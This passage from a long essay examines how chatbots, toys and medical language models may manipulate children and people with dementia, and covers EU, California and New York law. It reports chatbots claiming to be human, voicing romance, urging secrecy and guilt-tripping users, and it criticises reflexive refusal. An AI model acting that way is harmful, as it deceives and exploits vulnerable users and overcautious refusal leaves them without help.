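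Some researchers ask for assent more than once. For *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish team filmed caregivers helping people with dementia to move, and asked for assent around the time of each recording. Its rule was to exclude anyone who seemed displeased, anxious or agitated, or whose response was unclear. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a study on a hospital ward, an assistant looked for agreement or objection in patients' faces and body language as well as their words.

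Bue also objected, though indirectly. After Billie said it had feelings for him, he wrote, "Well let wait and see". A researcher trained in these methods would have taken that as a reason to stop, or at least to slow down.

### Comforting falsehoods and robot pets

Many carers would say it is sometimes acceptable to tell a person with dementia something false. Suppose a woman in a nursing home, whose husband died six years ago, asks when he will be back. If a nurse tells her he is dead, she may grieve as if for the first time, then ask again later that day. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* reports that lying is common but controversial in dementia care, and that many professional carers admit to it even when it breaches their codes of practice.

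The case for the lie is that the truth hurts the woman, she can't remember it, and none of her decisions depend on it. Under Barnhill's definition, a lie that serves her interests may not be manipulation. Noggle would call it manipulation and count that against it, but he allows that manipulating someone may be justified if nothing else would bring her to a better state of mind. That justification fits Linda's trip to the hardware store better than the nurse's lie, because Linda distracted her husband hoping he would drop a plan based on a false belief, while the nurse leaves a false belief in place.

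The case against such lies starts with their frequent use to control people. An early study by Blum, described in the paper on lies, followed families caring for relatives at home. They routinely used "little white lies", tricks and going along with what the person said, mainly for informal social control. A lie that spares a widow pain also saves busy ward staff twenty minutes, and she cannot tell which purpose it served. She may realise in a lucid hour that everyone has been humouring her. She may also be someone who always wanted people to be honest with her. The nurse can often avoid choosing between the lie and the painful truth by asking what her husband was like.

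Robot pets raise a subtler version of the problem. Most Australian care homes don't let residents keep animals, according to *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, and a robot carries no diseases and can't suffer neglect. Ethical guidelines require staff to introduce a robot as a robot. In five Swedish dementia homes, Persson and colleagues found that care workers instead watched how residents reacted and let them decide what the robot was. Some residents thought it was alive, some knew it wasn't, and others left the question open and cuddled it anyway, much as children do with dolls. But the editorial *Sociology of emotion and affect*, which summarises the study, mentions that some residents became angry because they felt manipulated into playing with a fake animal.

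Their anger is a strong argument against assuming that people with dementia won't notice or won't mind. The residents who played along support the other side, because someone who knowingly pretends hasn't acquired a false belief. The residents who thought the pet was alive are harder to judge. Staff told them nothing false, but on the trickery account it matters whether the staff hoped they would form that belief.

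*Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that social robots can improve mood and quality of life and reduce loneliness. Results varied with the robot, the person's living situation and the severity of the dementia. Paro, a robotic baby seal, appeared to help people with advanced dementia more. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots* adds that Paro can reduce stress and encourage residents and caregivers to socialise. The 2025 review also raises the worry that such robots infantilize patients, and notes that studies of digital treatment for older people rarely discuss ethics.

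This is weak evidence about companion chatbots, because Paro responds to touch and sound but can't claim to be a real person living in New York. A chatbot might still help an isolated older person. Linda said she would have no objection to an AI that guided someone out of a slump, though she did object to the chatbot's romantic talk. Julie objected to it lying about being real.

Someone who approves of the nurse's lie still has good reason to condemn Billie's. The nurse knows the woman, can see her face and can try something else if the lie upsets her. The lie also keeps the woman safely where she is. Billie's answer led a confused man to go out in the dark, when the truth would at worst have disappointed him.

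### What adults should share with children

Several protections for children also suit adults, because they don't depend on the listener growing up. A chatbot should tell the truth when someone sincerely asks whether it is a person. It should take hesitation as a no, repeat an important fact when a decision depends on it, and never propose a meeting that can't take place. Hohl's condition about leaving room for other people matters as much to a man whose social life has shrunk to his family and Facebook as it does to a child. These protections could apply to every user, so people would benefit without needing a diagnosis or feeling singled out. A user who mentions a stroke and confusion, as Bue did, has given the company a reason to take further care.

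Other protections would be demeaning. One purpose of assent is to let children practise making decisions, which a man who has been making them for fifty years doesn't need. If he had to get his daughter's permission to use a chatbot, he would lose a freedom he has had all his adult life, perhaps on no evidence but his age. Banning chatbots from flirting with anyone over seventy would be insulting too, since many older people might enjoy a romance they know is artificial. *Development and pilot validation of a European ethical framework* states that someone with dementia remains the same, equally valued person throughout the illness.

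The police who came to the Wongbandues' house would presumably have stopped a six-year-old from setting off for New York alone at night. They treated Bue as an adult who was free to leave, and he died. But a rule that let officers detain any confused old man who wanted to catch a train would also do a great deal of harm.

Adults, unlike young children, can also name someone to make medical decisions for them later, while they are still able to decide. They could similarly choose whom a chatbot should alert and about what. The protection would then rest on their own choice rather than on a stranger's opinion of their mental capacity. But they would have to choose early, and many people don't know that they are declining until the decline is well under way.

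## Laws against exploiting age or disability

The European Union's AI Act protects children, older people and people with disabilities under a single provision. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Recent laws in California and New York instead mostly protect people under 18, and they list particular things a chatbot must not do to a child, whether or not the child comes to harm.

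### The four conditions of Article 5(1)(b)

The ban has applied since February 2025, the month in which the Commission issued the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, points out, so a court could read the Act differently. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four conditions must all hold:

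1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person has because of age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

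The vulnerability has to come from belonging to one of the listed groups. Anyone under 18 counts as a child, and an older person may qualify because of reduced cognitive capacity, even without dementia. Loneliness doesn't qualify, since anybody can be lonely. A regulator using this provision to protect Leo, the thirteen-year-old with nobody to sit with at lunch, would have to rely on his age.

The Commission takes exploitation to mean "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a harmful way. Leo's kind maths teacher does him no harm, so she doesn't exploit his vulnerability under this definition, whatever her motives. But the definition makes harm part of both the second and fourth conditions, so it doesn't cover influence that is unfair but harmless.

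The ban can apply even if nobody intended to distort users' behaviour, because it also covers systems that have that effect. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to promote a healthy lifestyle that instead exploits some users' weaknesses, leading them to exercise so hard that they have heart attacks. The company can be liable for this unintended harm if it failed to take suitable precautions. The example illustrates the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(a), but the Commission interprets the distortion condition in the same way for both. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by not checking what its model has learned to do.

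The Act doesn't define significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, whether it lasts or accumulates, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Harm that would be minor for an adult may be significant for a child. Where the evidence is uncertain, the Commission recommends caution. The company must also have been able to foresee the harm, so it isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in his life that it couldn't have known about.

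### Techniques that would work on anyone

Article 5(1)(a) concerns the technique more than the target. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) does not require this impairment because, the Commission explains, the listed vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

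This approach avoids much of the difficulty that the bypassing-reason view has with young children. A regulator doesn't have to show that a toy impaired a three-year-old's reasoning, which is limited to begin with. The regulator still has to show that the toy changed the child's behavior, and it can be hard to say what the child would have done otherwise.

The Commission describes manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) as covert in most cases, but also includes techniques that people notice and still can't resist. A companion chatbot that openly begs a user to stay could therefore be covered if the article's other conditions are met.

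If both provisions might apply, the Commission asks whether the technique would work regardless of the person's particular vulnerability. Had Thongbue Wongbandue lived in Europe, his case would probably have come under Article 5(1)(a), since "Big sis Billie" would presumably have told anyone that it was real. A regulator would normally consider how such a lie affects an average member of the group the system reaches, but may look at one person's situation when an average is hard to apply, such as when the messages are highly personal. The "AI" label on Billie's messages would count in the company's favour but wouldn't settle the matter, because the Commission accepts that people can be deceived despite a notice.

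### A toy fox that acts sad

The Commission's examples involving children include a toy that offers praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing compulsively. A third is a system that simulates human emotion and so fosters an unhealthy attachment. The ban does not cover learning tools or ordinary games.

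Suppose Mia, who is seven, has a plush fox with a language model inside. When she says she has to stop playing, the fox says in a small voice that it will be all alone. The toy is on the market, so the first condition holds. The second probably does too, because Mia may well believe the fox. The Commission notes that children are less able to judge what is real and more likely to become attached to an AI system.

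The third condition is less certain. The fox has changed Mia's behaviour only slightly if she plays for five more minutes and then goes to dinner, but substantially if she gets out of bed most nights to keep it company.

The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. A case based on five lost minutes one evening would almost certainly fail, but one based on months of poor sleep, or a gradual loss of interest in playing with other children, might succeed. A regulator would need evidence of how such toys affect children, and the published tests mostly recorded what the toys said to testers.

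In another of the Commission's examples, a companionship system whose human-like manner makes users more engaged is outside the ban, as long as it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The same design could therefore be lawful in one product and illegal in another, depending on the harm it is likely to cause. Under the pressure account, the fox manipulates Mia the first time it makes her feel guilty about leaving, but the Act doesn't prohibit that by itself.

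Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's heaviest fines, which is one reason the Commission gives for interpreting the bans narrowly. Without a harm threshold, a regulator could fine a company whose piano-practice app sounded disappointed when a child skipped a day. But a high threshold also leaves companies free, under this provision, to manipulate children in small ways, even though people object to manipulation that does no harm.

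National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the enforcement system as "highly fragmented and decentralized". Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the Commission's example of an AI toy on its *Prohibited practices* page to illustrate Article 5(1)(b).

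### When the fox asks for a new coat

EU consumer law fills part of this gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices. The European Commission notes that the directive doesn't require significant harm. A practice need only be likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

Article 5(3) of the directive also adjusts this standard for vulnerable consumers. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the choices only of a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this. Authorities then judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. This is close to asking what a speaker should expect of listeners in that group.

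The directive ends with a list of practices that are always unfair. One is advertising that directly urges children to buy a product, or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. If the fox told Mia to ask her mother for its new winter coat, and this counted as advertising, the company would break the rule whether or not Mia asked. "Please don't go" is harder to fit into consumer law because the fox isn't selling anything at that moment, although longer play may well lead to sales later.

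### California's laws

On 13 October 2025, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced a set of child-safety bills that included SB 243, California's first chatbot law of this kind. It requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), companies have extra duties toward minors. They must tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them periodically to take a break, and prevent sexually explicit material. These extra duties apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025).

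On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the enacted text. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior, such as discouraging a child from taking breaks. By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, the chatbot can't build on earlier conversations, and push notifications are off. Only a parent can change these settings.

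If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. When it notifies a parent, it must also tell the child. This requirement resembles the American Academy of Pediatrics' view that adults who override a child should do so openly.

In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving harm. Families can also sue, but only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

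The law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties begin. Unless lawmakers intervene, companies may have fewer specific duties toward Californian children in early 2027 than they had in 2026.

Newsom signed a law about toys on the same day. According to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), nobody may make or sell a toy for children under 16 that includes a companion chatbot until 2031. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, says the pause is meant to give lawmakers time to modernise the rules. Mia's fox would probably be illegal to sell in California however it behaved when she left. A simple doll that cried on a timer might still be legal, and so might a toy that couldn't sustain a relationship from one conversation to the next, because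 that ability is part of the definition of a companion chatbot.

### New York's list

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. Although the term refers to AI companions, the law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, including a general assistant. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

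| Conduct toward a child | California (SB 1119) | New York (S. 9051-B) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about its nature | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions |
| Claims about a bond | Claiming to understand the child through a special relationship; expressing romantic interest | Implying any personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure |
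| Flattery | Praise that is excessive for the context | Any flattery or sycophancy |
| Emotional influence | Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | Making emotional appeals; raising the child's feelings unprompted |
| Secrecy and isolation | Discouraging the child from telling adults about health or safety concerns; encouraging the child to hide use | Encouraging secrecy, self-isolation or avoidance of adult help |
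| Prolonged use | Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often | Pursuing engagement at the expense of safety guardrails |
| Spending | Presenting a purchase or gift as necessary to keep the relationship | Not named |

Both legislatures list specific conduct, so they don't have to define manipulation. A false claim to be human is trickery, a complaint about a break is pressure, and advice to keep things from adults can deepen a child's isolation, but a prosecutor doesn't have to decide which of these accounts of manipulation is correct. Both lists would cover the Daenerys character's alleged declarations of love to Sewell Setzer and ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine not to open up to his mother.

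In New York, Mia's fox would break the law the first time it said it would be lonely, even if she laughed and went to dinner, because the statement suggests that the fox has human emotions and is also an emotional appeal. The law goes furthest in protecting gullible children, since it counts an output as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". California's definition of psychological harm refers instead to "a reasonable child", which is perhaps fairer to companies but leaves out the children who are easiest to fool.

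### Whether companies can tell what is banned

In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The New York law doesn't define flattery, so a cautious lawyer might worry about a chatbot telling a girl that her solution to a hard equation was brilliant. The ban on personal opinions applies even when a child asks for one, so a chatbot that names Saturn as its favourite planet seems to break the law.

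The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify such cases, and a company can usually avoid the problem by having its chatbot say that the answer is right and explain why. But because the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, companies may make their chatbots duller than anyone intended. California's wording is better on this point because it prohibits only excessive praise. European companies, by contrast, can tell fairly easily whether a toy acts sad, but not how much harm a regulator would consider significant.

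### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what American legislatures can prohibit. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted the sale of violent video games to minors, holding that children also have a right to receive speech. A chatbot company could argue that a ban on opinions or emotional appeals likewise restricts speech based on its content.

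Supporters can reply that these laws regulate how a product behaves toward a child, and that a company has no right to deceive its customers. Courts haven't settled how far that argument holds. The judge in the Garcia case was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage, but she was ruling on a lawsuit over a death, not on a statute. The rule against claiming to be human is probably the easiest to defend, since the claim is false and the company gains from it. The rule against opinions looks much harder to defend. Both laws are severable, so if a court struck down one part, the rest would survive.

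The federal government may also object. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, while Congress has done little itself.

### Useful services that children might lose

In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, explaining that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether" (quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 1064*). The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) similarly objects that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors every day.

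Neither of the new laws stops a child from using a chatbot for homework. OpenAI supported California's law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Support from a large company is weak evidence that the law suits everyone, because smaller companies may find it harder to comply. California partly allows for this by exempting companies with annual revenue under $500 million from independent audits until 2032.

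New York's law seems likely to prevent some harmless uses. A history app that let a ten-year-old interview Cleopatra would suggest that the chatbot was a human character, even if the child knew it wasn't. The law exempts research assistance, but only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. It would also prohibit much of the relational style that most adolescents and parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred, and parents can't opt out for their child.

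Two of New York's rules could make it harder to help a child in danger. A chatbot must not bring up a child's feelings unprompted, so it might have to stay silent when a boy sounds miserable but hasn't said so. It also must not use anything he said about his mental health in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Sewell Setzer's last messages looked innocent to anyone who didn't know what he had said earlier. The limit on memory has a sound privacy reason, since a company could use a child's old confidences to hold his attention. But California's limit is better because it has an exception for information necessary to keep the child safe.

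### Checking everyone's age

A company can't treat children differently without knowing which users are children. New York requires it to check a user's age before offering the features banned for children, and the user's own statement that she is an adult isn't enough. Adults who want a flirtatious or friendly chatbot must prove their age, and some will reasonably dislike giving a companion app that information. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but a court might be less willing to uphold age checks for a chatbot that offers opinions.

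New York's law makes age checks less intrusive by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information afterwards unless another law requires it to be kept. California relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device or app store.

A company can avoid age checks in either state by giving every user the protections meant for children. That would also protect confused adults, who otherwise get little more than general notices under both laws. Bue's chatbot, for example, couldn't have claimed to be a woman waiting for him in New York. But many adults would lose a kind of conversation they enjoy and understand, and in California the company would have to limit adults to two hours a day until it knew they weren't children.

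## Rules drawn from assent, and a language model that explains an operation to a child

The New York and California laws mostly restrict what companies' chatbots may do to a child. Medical assent also covers what an adult should do when seeking a child's agreement. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), a group at Oxford, argue that a language model could do part of this work by explaining a procedure at each child's level and helping the child say what she thinks of it.

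### The Oxford proposal

Emily, an invented patient, is eleven and has scoliosis. Two years in a brace haven't stopped her spine from curving, so her doctors recommend an operation to fuse it. Emily loves gymnastics and is afraid of losing flexibility, but she says little in appointments. Her father wants the operation, while her mother would rather continue with the brace. From home, Emily asks the hospital's language model whether she will be able to carry her school backpack, and it helps her list questions for the surgeon. Each parent also uses the model separately, and the staff read the transcripts to learn what worries each family member. After several weeks of using the model and attending ordinary appointments, the family chooses the operation.

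Some children may find software less intimidating than a doctor, and they can ask it the same question repeatedly without taking up clinic time. Allen and colleagues cite evidence that interactive consent tools for pediatric trials improved both parents' and children's understanding. In a companion paper, *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) reject the idea that an autonomous patient decides alone, because good decisions depend on support from other people and sources of knowledge. A language model could be one of those supports.

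Allen and colleagues also admit serious risks. A model may state falsehoods, miss signs of distress, or keep supplying details to an increasingly anxious parent. Busy doctors may leave the whole conversation to it. The proposal would therefore require a clinician to review the interactions and a pediatrician to follow up, and parents would normally have to authorize its use by anyone under 16. In response to critics, they point out that hurried appointments already leave many children with a poor understanding of their treatment. But Emily's case is hypothetical, and they say researchers still need to study how real families would use such a system.

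Their sample output shows one of the difficulties. They had ChatGPT explain an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the body with a camera on a thin tube. The version for a twelve-year-old says that most people don't feel pain, while the version for an eight-year-old says "you might get sleepy so it doesn't hurt at all". The model made the explanation simpler but also more certain, and gave the younger child a promise that her doctor might not be able to keep. Nurses interviewed for *How nurses use reassurance* tried to avoid such false reassurance and preferred to tell children what they would feel and for how long.

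Allen and colleagues are most cautious about refusal. They accept that a clinician may offer reasons while a patient is deciding, but they object to prompting a competent young person to reconsider after an informed refusal, especially when software does the prompting. Unlike a doctor, whose appointment ends, a program could ask again every evening until the patient gave in. They think such repeated prompting would probably be coercion, although on the pressure account it could be manipulation well before the pressure became too much to resist.

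Their definition of manipulation is less helpful with children. It covers influence that manages information or exploits biases "to serve the manipulator's ends", so it might not cover a hospital model that misled a child purely for her own good. The American Academy of Pediatrics' rule against deceiving a child who must have treatment has no exception for deception meant to benefit the child.

### A nine-year-old who refuses

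The following conversation is invented, but its medical facts come from Oxford University Hospitals' *Tonsil Surgery (Tonsillectomy)*, a leaflet for parents. Tess is nine and has had repeated bouts of tonsillitis for more than a year. Her parents have agreed to an operation in three weeks to remove her tonsils. The hospital's language model asks what she knows about it, and she types, "I'm not having it." When it asks what worries her most, she says she might wake up while the doctors are cutting.

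The model can explain that she will be asleep throughout and that the anaesthetist will stay with her. If she asks whether it will hurt afterward, the answer is yes. Her throat will be sorest around the third day, and she will need regular pain medicine for a week. If she wants to know what could go wrong, the model can tell her that about two children in a hundred go back to hospital because of bleeding, and that one in a hundred needs a second operation.

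The model should also tell Tess about the alternatives, which include antibiotics and waiting. Some children grow out of these infections, so the hospital waits at least a year before considering surgery. That information gives Tess an argument for her own side, and a model that left it out would be steering her by omission.

| Subject | Explains or comforts | Manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | "Your throat will hurt for a while. You'll have two weeks off school to get better." | "You get two weeks off school, and you can eat crisps!" |
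| Fear | "That's a sensible thing to worry about. Mum or Dad can stay until you're asleep." | "Only little children worry about that." |
| Courage | "You can be scared and still ask questions." | "I know you're brave, so you'll say yes." |
| Choice | "I'll tell the doctors you said no. They'll want to talk to you about it." | "Would you like the gas or the needle?" |
| Parents | "You could tell your parents what you just told me." | "Your mum will be so upset if you don't have it." |

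Several of the manipulative replies could be true. Tess would get two weeks off school, and the hospital recommends crisps because they help keep the healing area clean. But if the model mentioned only these, it would draw her attention away from the sore throat, which is manipulation on the trickery account even if every statement is true. Mentioning the crisps would be a harmless joke if she already knew about the pain.

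Praise for bravery is harder to judge. *Paediatric Pain Medicine* recommends telling a child in pain "You are so brave", and in *Children's psychological perceptions and responses to pain and fear during venipuncture*, a nine-year-old boy said that a nurse's praise had made him feel stronger. But *When the Child Is Not Heard* (Georgousopoulou and Manomenidis, 2026) criticizes the ideal of the quiet, "good" patient, because a child may keep still out of fear or because she doesn't know she is allowed to object. Timing probably resolves much of this conflict. Praise during or after a needle helps a child cope, but praise before she has decided whether to have it makes refusing look cowardly. If Tess says no, the model could just as truthfully tell her that refusing took courage.

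Asking whether she wants gas or a needle ignores her refusal of the operation. Even if she later agreed, the model couldn't promise her the gas, since that would depend on the anaesthetist, but it could suggest that she ask.

Some research seems to support distracting Tess rather than talking about her fears. *Role of information and preparation for improvement of pediatric perioperative care* reports that children show less distress around an operation when staff use humor and distraction, and more when staff offer empathy and reassurance. However, adults may offer more reassurance to children who are already upset, which would produce the same pattern. The findings also concern getting through an operation, while Tess is still deciding what she thinks of hers. A joke can help her while a nurse inserts a tube she knows about, but a joke meant to keep her from noticing that she has agreed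 works like the toddler's choice of jumpers.

If Tess still says no, the model should stop trying to change her mind and tell the staff. It shouldn't assure her that the operation won't happen, because it can't decide that. *The involvement and autonomy of young children undergoing elective paediatric cardiac surgery* (Alderson, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes what staff can do when a child firmly resists a planned operation. They can restrain her, sedate or distract her, or respect her refusal, at least for now. The team interviewed 45 hospital staff and other experts, and found that at least one leading heart surgery centre had followed a zero-restraint policy for over a decade. Anaesthetists said that children came back terrified after staff had held them down. If doctors can delay some heart operations while they explain more, they can probably delay Tess's.

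In Britain, refusals like hers have more effect than you would expect from the law. According to *Living bioethics, theories and children's consent to heart surgery*, courts can authorize doctors to treat an unwilling child but can't require them to, and children successfully refuse treatment every day.

### Seven rules for a system that addresses a child

The seven rules below are an extrapolation from the elements of assent, which do not cover AI. Some of the rules are closer to medical practice than others.

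Assent requires adults to tell a child what to expect from a procedure, and an AI system should also tell her what it is and what it is for. A nurse doesn't have to explain that she is a person, but a system should explain what it is because children may treat it as a social actor. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) found that children aged 6 to 11 approached AI toys this way. Tess should know that she is typing to a computer program, that the hospital uses it to explain operations, and that staff can read what she writes. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* adds that families should know that a human professional remains responsible and that they can decline such a tool without losing their usual care.

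The model should check what Tess has understood. This comes from the clinician's duty to assess both a child's understanding and the pressures on her. The model could ask Tess to explain in her own words what will happen while she is asleep, and then ask whether anyone has told her what to answer. It shouldn't decide whether she is competent to consent, a task that Allen and colleagues deliberately leave out of their proposal.

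The model should never use guilt or secrecy, or withdraw affection when a child disagrees. The bans on guilt and withdrawing affection follow from the Academy's concern about inappropriate pressure, and Hohl's ban on sanctions supports them. The ban on secrecy is a looser inference from parental permission, since parents can't protect a child well if someone is teaching her to hide things from them. Tess may choose to keep a worry private, but the model mustn't ask her to.

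When a child refuses or says goodbye, the system should accept it at once. This rule draws on the weight that medicine gives to dissent. Adults may still have to overrule a child's refusal of treatment, but once she refuses, the system should stop trying to persuade her and at most tell her that she can come back with questions. She doesn't have to refuse in words. In *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood*, a trial of a learning app with four- to six-year-olds, researchers didn't require a child to continue if she moved away from the activity or persistently lost interest. A goodbye should be even easier to accept than a refusal of surgery, because a child rarely loses anything by closing a chat.

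The system should not offer a choice that nobody will honor. This rule comes directly from the Academy's 1995 statement on assent, but William Bartholome, the statement's primary author, later disagreed with that part. He argued that doctors should always ask for a child's assent, and should apologize if they have to treat her over her objection. Navin and Wasserman (2019) take his side in *Pediatric Assent and Treating Children Over Objection*. Bob Macauley, who then chaired the Academy's bioethics committee, replied that "a choice is only a choice if it's really a choice", according to Reuters Health's *Pediatricians told child assent is an important, moral obligation*. Careful wording can give both sides much of what they want. The system can ask Tess "What do you think about the operation?" to invite her view without implying, as "Shall we go ahead?" would, that her answer will settle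 the matter.

Protection should depend on the child's capacity and on what is at stake. Assent already varies with maturity, and refusals carry less weight when treatment is urgent. Allen and colleagues would have a model treat 16- and 17-year-olds as capable of deciding unless there was reason to doubt it. Some younger patients would also decide for themselves if a clinician judged them mature enough, which lawyers in England call Gillick competence. Tess would get simpler explanations and more adult oversight than these patients. A child's age affects how much detail she needs, but she should hear the truth at any age.

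Finally, the system should not displace parents and other adults. Assent accompanies a parent's permission, and it works best when people the child trusts help her think. Emily's model follows this rule when it helps her write questions for her surgeon. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), one parent objected, "I don't want them always going to the chatbot."

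### A twelve-year-old at midnight

Robyn, another invented child, is twelve and uses a general chatbot for her French homework. Just after midnight she writes that nobody at school talks to her and that the chatbot is her only friend.

A cautious company might have its chatbot say it can't discuss a topic and show a list of helplines. Child-safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) challenged the idea that refusing is a baseline for safety. They thought a chatbot should ask a young person for context when it needs more to respond well. Parents and developmental psychology experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) similarly favored "soft stops" over abrupt refusals.

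Robyn's chatbot could say that this sounds lonely and ask whether something happened today. It could add that it is an AI, so it can help her think about school but can't sit with her at lunch. It could also say "It was a good idea to tell someone," which is as warm as "I'm glad you told me" but doesn't claim a feeling. If she hinted at hurting herself, the chatbot should ask about it directly, give her a crisis line and urge her to wake an adult she trusts.

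Some replies that sound kind would break the rules. "I'll always be here for you" is a promise the company may not keep, and it suggests she needs nobody else. "They don't deserve you" turns her against classmates the chatbot knows almost nothing about. "This stays between us" encourages secrecy, and is probably false if the company stores her messages.

To follow the rule about other adults, the chatbot could ask Robyn who has been easiest to talk to lately, and she might think of an aunt, a teacher or a girl from her old school. The rule doesn't mean telling her to talk to her mother, who might be the best person to help but might also be part of the problem. When Robyn types "ok night", the chatbot should say good night, because even a friendly question about tomorrow could keep her up another half hour. If she had said something that suggested danger, the chatbot would be justified in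 sending one more message with the crisis line, but not in pleading with her to stay.

### Where the analogy with medicine weakens

Tess's model works inside a hospital, and many of the conditions that make assent work there are missing from Robyn's bedroom.

A doctor has a duty to act in Tess's interests, while the company behind Robyn's chatbot may earn more if she keeps coming back. The bans on guilt, secrecy and false choices still apply to the chatbot, and this difference makes them more important. But a doctor may sometimes treat Tess against her will because the doctor is responsible for her health, and a chatbot has no comparable responsibility for Robyn that would justify keeping her in a conversation for her own good. Clinical review is also a poor fit for Robyn's chats, because they reveal far more of her private life than a few questions about an operation would.

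Parental permission is also weaker for a chatbot than for an operation. A parent permits an operation after someone has explained its particular risks, but Robyn's mother may have agreed to an account months ago so that her daughter could practice French. The rule about parents therefore has to change. A chatbot should keep a child connected to adults, but it can't treat an old account setting as permission for everything that follows, and it shouldn't demand fresh permission before a lonely girl can talk. If Robyn herself says the chatbot may remember all her secrets, that shows what she wants, but a young child's assent was never meant to be sufficient authorization by itself.

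Tess also has one decision to make about one operation, whereas Robyn never decided to make a chatbot her only friend. Medical practice has a partial answer. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* describes one kind of assent as drawing out a child's preferences throughout an illness, and the researchers in the learning-app trial watched for reluctance in every session. A chatbot could similarly check from time to time how its conversations fit with the rest of a child's life.

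But the rules drawn from assent partly fail in Robyn's case. Every reply she received could be honest, and the chatbot could accept every goodbye, while she gradually stopped trying to make friends. Judging that requires a test like the one used for Leo's teacher, based on whether an influence relies on loneliness and makes it worse. Someone must also notice the change. In interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents tended to react to single remarks, whereas the experts looked for patterns over time, such as sustained dependence. A company can detect such a pattern only if it keeps some record of what a child has said.

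The last difference is whether the child's age is known. The hospital has Tess's date of birth, but Robyn's chatbot may have only her homework as evidence of her age. The chatbot then can't adjust its protection to a known age, but it can still respond to what she reveals, explaining more simply if she seems confused and taking more care if she seems distressed. The rules about honesty, guilt and goodbyes still apply, because they don't depend on age.

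### Protecting adolescents too much

Suppose the company sent Robyn's mother a summary of the midnight conversation without telling Robyn. Her mother might comfort her the next day. But Robyn might also conclude that nothing she writes is private, and say nothing the next time she feels that way.

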